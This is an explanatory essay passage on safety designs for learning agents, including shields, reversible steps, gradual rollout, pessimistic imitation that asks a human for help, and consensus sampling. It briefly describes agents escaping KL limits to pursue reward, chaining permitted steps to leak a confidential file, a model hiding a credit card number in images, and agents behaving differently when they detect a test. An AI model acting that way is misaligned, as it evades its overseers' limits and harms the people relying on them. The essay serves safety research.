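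A permitted-action list relies on the people who write it. Plaut and colleagues note that some research on safe learning assumes the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic. Shielding is a less demanding method, in which a separate program checks each action against a formal safety rule and blocks those that could break it. The shield needs its own model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, and it will miss any hazard the model omits.

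Designers can instead allow only steps that they can undo. A missed disaster then causes only the loss involved in undoing it. Suppose Shortcut's disaster causes a loss of 50 when undoing it works and the full 10,000 when it doesn't. Shortcut is better than Routine only if undoing works in more than about 90% of disasters. People also have to notice the disaster in time to undo it.

Reversibility has to come from the environment, for instance from a backup that the agent can't alter, because an agent whose model omits the disaster will predict that Shortcut leaves nothing to undo. A backup can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client after a mistake.

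Many mathematical guarantees for learning agents assume that every error is recoverable. Others compare the agent only with what was still possible after its errors. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by that standard, an agent that has entered Hell, where every action gives the same low reward, is doing as well as it can.

### Gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, people use an agent in a small number of cases and expand its use only if nothing goes wrong. The evidence is a count of incidents, so it does not depend on the agent's estimates. But ruling out a rare disaster takes many safe trials. As with the ambiguity sets that shrink with data, the 95% upper limit on the chance of disaster per trial is about 3/N after N safe trials. After 3,000 safe trials, the designers can conclude with 95% confidence only that this chance is below about 1 in 1,000.

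| Safe trials required | Upper limit on the chance of disaster, at 95% confidence | Chance that Shortcut passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 trillion |

An upper limit of 1 in 1,000 is weak reassurance for a widely used system, because it still allows about 1,000 disasters in the next million uses. The trials must also resemble later use, and they may not if the first users are unusually careful, later users bring new kinds of task, or the agent can tell that it is being tested.

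The trials themselves are also dangerous. Even if the designers stop at the first disaster, a rollout of Shortcut may cause a loss of 10,000. The rollout is much safer if they can cap that loss at 100 during the early stages.

### An imitator that asks for help

The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed only predicts what a person, called the demonstrator, would do. It never estimates how dangerous an action is. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can also defer to a mentor, but it has to predict rewards to decide when to defer.

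The imitator has many models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that it updates as it watches the demonstrator act. A model is credible if it passes the same test as in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, where a smaller α lets in more models. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model gives it:

I(a) = min over credible models m of m(a)

These probabilities usually add up to less than one. The imitator uses the remainder to ask for help, so the chance that it asks is

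θ = 1 − Σ I(a)

When the imitator asks for help, the demonstrator chooses the action. Suppose there are two credible models. One predicts that people take Shortcut 1% of the time, the other predicts 0.2%, and both predict Routine the rest of the time. The imitator takes Shortcut with probability 0.2% and Routine with probability 99%, and asks for help the other 0.8% of the time. If a third credible model predicted that people never take Shortcut, the imitator would never choose it on its own.

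If the true model of the demonstrator is credible, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator may also choose the action after a request for help, so the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times its probability if the demonstrator always acted. Over ten steps with θ at 1% or less, the probability of a sequence of actions can grow by a factor of at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.1. The corresponding limit is 10 billion for a quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 at each step.

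This design also handles the stop button better than an overconfident imitator does. If one credible model predicts that people would press the button and another predicts that they would carry on, the design gives both actions a low probability and almost always asks. It fails to ask only if all its credible models wrongly predict that people would carry on.

### What the theorems guarantee

All of this requires the true model of the demonstrator to be in the imitator's class and to stay credible. The probability that it is credible at every step is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight, so α must be far below w, as with the guardrail. The designers have to estimate w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on how. They also concede that no computational model will match a real person exactly. If every credible model wrongly predicted that people take Shortcut at least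 5% of the time, the imitator would also take it at least 5% of the time.

A second theorem limits the requests for help. With N possible actions, and θ as the chance of asking at each step,

the expected total of θ³ over all steps ≤ N × (24/w + 12)/α³

Because the total of the cubes is finite, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, but the number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, if the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the total of the cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

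The limit is also extremely loose. Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem would limit the total to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged about 487 requests for help per run. No client needed anything in more than half of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in roughly 4% of the remaining steps.

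The clients in this test would leave for good if the recommendations clearly didn't suit them. Some insisted on a Michelin star, for example, and would leave if recommended a single restaurant without one. The imitator had no information that clients could leave, but no client left. The test was easy in one respect, because the true model was always in the imitator's model class.

A third theorem covers events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. As such an event's probability under the demonstrator falls towards zero, its probability under the imitator does too, but very slowly. With two actions, a w of 0.1, an α of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the theorem is useful only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 1 in 10³⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. The guarantee is much stronger for events that the demonstrator would never cause, since the imitator never causes them either,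 as long as the true model stays credible.

### Staying close to the imitator

An agent that only imitates people can't do much better than they do. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues therefore propose using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy for an agent that pursues reward. If π is the agent's policy and D is the demonstrator's, then

KL(π, D) ≤ KL(π, I)

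If the true model is credible, any agent within a given KL limit of the imitator I is also within that limit of the demonstrator D. The divergence from I is the average of ln(π(a)/I(a)) over the agent's actions. Since I(a) is never larger than D(a), replacing I(a) with D(a) cannot increase the divergence.

Suppose people take Shortcut 1% of the time, and the imitator has the two credible models from before. An agent that takes Shortcut 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.31 nats from the imitator but 0.14 nats from people. A limit on divergence from the imitator is therefore stricter than the same limit on divergence from people.

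With ordinary Bayesian imitation, an agent could switch to pursuing reward while adding about 21 nats of KL divergence. The theorem closes this loophole. If people would never make that switch, the true model gives it zero probability and so does the pessimistic imitator, which means any finite KL limit rules it out.

But the remedy doesn't tighten KL limits, which can still let an agent often take an action that people take very rarely. A quantilizer could use the pessimistic imitator instead. If it took each action with probability at most I(a)/q, that probability would also be at most D(a)/q, so its 1/q bound would hold relative to the people themselves.

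In 2024, nobody had a practical way to build this imitator. It requires a weight for every model in an enormous class, but ordinary training produces a single network whose predictions average over the possibilities. Cohen and colleagues called the problem open and said it might need new ideas. They thought an ensemble could be progress, but they were reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe was possible unless there was a strong argument that it covered all the relevant possibilities. Their 2025 version still describes the remedy as a theoretical alternative.

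### Later attempts

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that developers can run on existing models. It combines k models, of which at least s should be safe, without knowing which ones they are. The method picks a model at random, generates an answer with it, and accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the k models give the answer) / (average of all k probabilities)

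If consensus sampling rejects an answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. Suppose two of three models give a dangerous answer with probability 0.0001 and the third gives it with probability 0.5. Picking a model at random would produce that answer 17% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 4, consensus sampling produces it at most 0.04% of the time. With s = 1, the rule depends on the lowest probability that any model assigns to an answer, as in the pessimistic imitator, so a single bad model can block every answer.

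Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator with three sources, one of which invisibly hid a credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned such a picture. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts at R = 1, but answered all of them at R = 4. However, zero failures in 30 prompts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%, and they deliberately made the bad source easy to exclude.

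The method needs safe models that often give similar probabilities to the same answers. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9ᴿ. When R is 20, this limit is 12%, but the risk may be 20 times that of the safe models. For language models, the overlap may shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so a risk of 0.04% per prompt could add up to about 33% over 1,000 prompts.

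Consensus sampling doesn't protect against a hazard that all the models have missed. If three models learned from the same data and all of them always choose Shortcut, the method accepts it on the first try. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that gives suspect models less weight and excludes those it identifies as unsafe for a task. This helps when a minority of the models are unsafe, but not when every model makes the same error.

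Plaut and colleagues instead have the agent ask a mentor for help whenever its situation is too far from those in which the mentor has already helped. They assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, such as when two spots on an X-ray measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. They prove that, even though the agent never observes any reward and mistakes can be permanent, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of requests both shrink towards zero.

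The rate of requests can shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the requests over T steps grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 requests for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Such a measure could fail on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, where the robot's camera images looked normal but the physics had changed.

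### Who decides what is dangerous

One objection is that these designs only move the problem, because someone's idea of what is dangerous lies behind each of them.

| Limit | What people have to get right |
|---|---|
| Cap on losses | Which losses to cap, and a mechanism that enforces the cap |
| Permitted actions | The safety of every action on the list |
| Reversible steps | Whether the undo works, and how soon they notice the harm |
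| Gradual rollout | Whether the trials resemble later use |
| Imitator that asks for help | The demonstrator's behaviour, and a class of models that includes it |

The objection is correct, but people often need to know much less than the agent would. Someone who puts only 100 in an account doesn't need to know how the agent might lose it, and a demonstrator may avoid Shortcut out of habit. People can also inspect a list or a cap before the agent acts, which is much harder with a learned model. But if they don't know that an action can leak data, they may permit it, and a spending cap won't limit the damage from the leak.

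Relying on a demonstrator also assumes that imitating people is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) give reasons for rejecting six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Their case does not cover ordinary accidents. If people take Shortcut 1% of the time, an accurate imitator will also take it 1% of the time.

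### Harm from permitted steps

An agent can also combine permitted steps into something harmful. A limit of 100 per payment does not prevent a hundred payments of 100. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but together they can leak the file. With 50 permitted actions, there are about 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten, far too many to check. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in consensus sampling, which classifies each answer as safe or unsafe and so misses harm that arises over several interactions.

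Designers can respond by limiting totals, such as the amount an agent may spend in a day, or by blocking one of the steps that a harmful combination needs. For example, an agent that can read confidential files can't email them to outsiders if it can't contact anyone outside the company. These measures work for combinations that the designers have thought of. The pessimistic imitator is more general because its predictions depend on everything that has happened so far. If people would never send an email after reading a confidential file, the imitator won't do so on its own, even though people often do each separately.

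### The cost of caution

Caution can also make an agent much less useful. Banning Shortcut leaves the agent with Routine's reward of 1, whereas capping the loss at 100 would let it earn 1.9, so a cap is better than a ban where designers can enforce one. Asking for help also reduces the reward. If each request takes demonstrator time worth 5 units of reward, asking in 0.8% of decisions reduces the average reward by 0.04 per decision, but asking in 20% of them removes all of Routine's reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behavior could limit superhuman ability, and they hope for an agent that is reasonably superhuman and not catastrophic.

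The number of requests could be a bigger problem. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen's 2021 post about the imitator, Paul Christiano described a case with N equally likely models of a person, only one of which is right. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At every other decision, just one wrong model disagrees with the rest. Each request eliminates only one model, so the imitator has to ask about N times to be safe. Christiano thought the true model's starting weight could be so small that this number would be impossibly large.

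Cohen agreed that his theorem gave an even worse limit, but he considered the case unrealistic. Most wrong models would make mistakes early and often, so the first requests should eliminate a large share of them. After that, the number of requests would depend mainly on how much weight the dangerous models had compared with the true one.

Vanessa Kosoy outlined a method that uses this comparison when a person chooses predictably between two actions. The agent asks the person only when the weights of the models behind each action are so close that dangerous models could determine the result. If those models have a combined weight of at most ε and the true model has a weight of at least δ, the method needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests. With ε at 0.001 and δ at 0.0001, that is about 20, compared with about 10,000 in Christiano's case. Christiano replied that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and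 nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

Christiano also asked whether waiting for help is safe. A driverless car on a winding road can't stop steering while it waits for an answer. Many copies of an agent may also meet the same unfamiliar event at once. If 1,000 copies each needed five minutes of the same person's time, the last copy would wait more than three days. Designers can give the agent a safe default, such as slowing down and pulling over, but they have to know in advance which defaults are safe.
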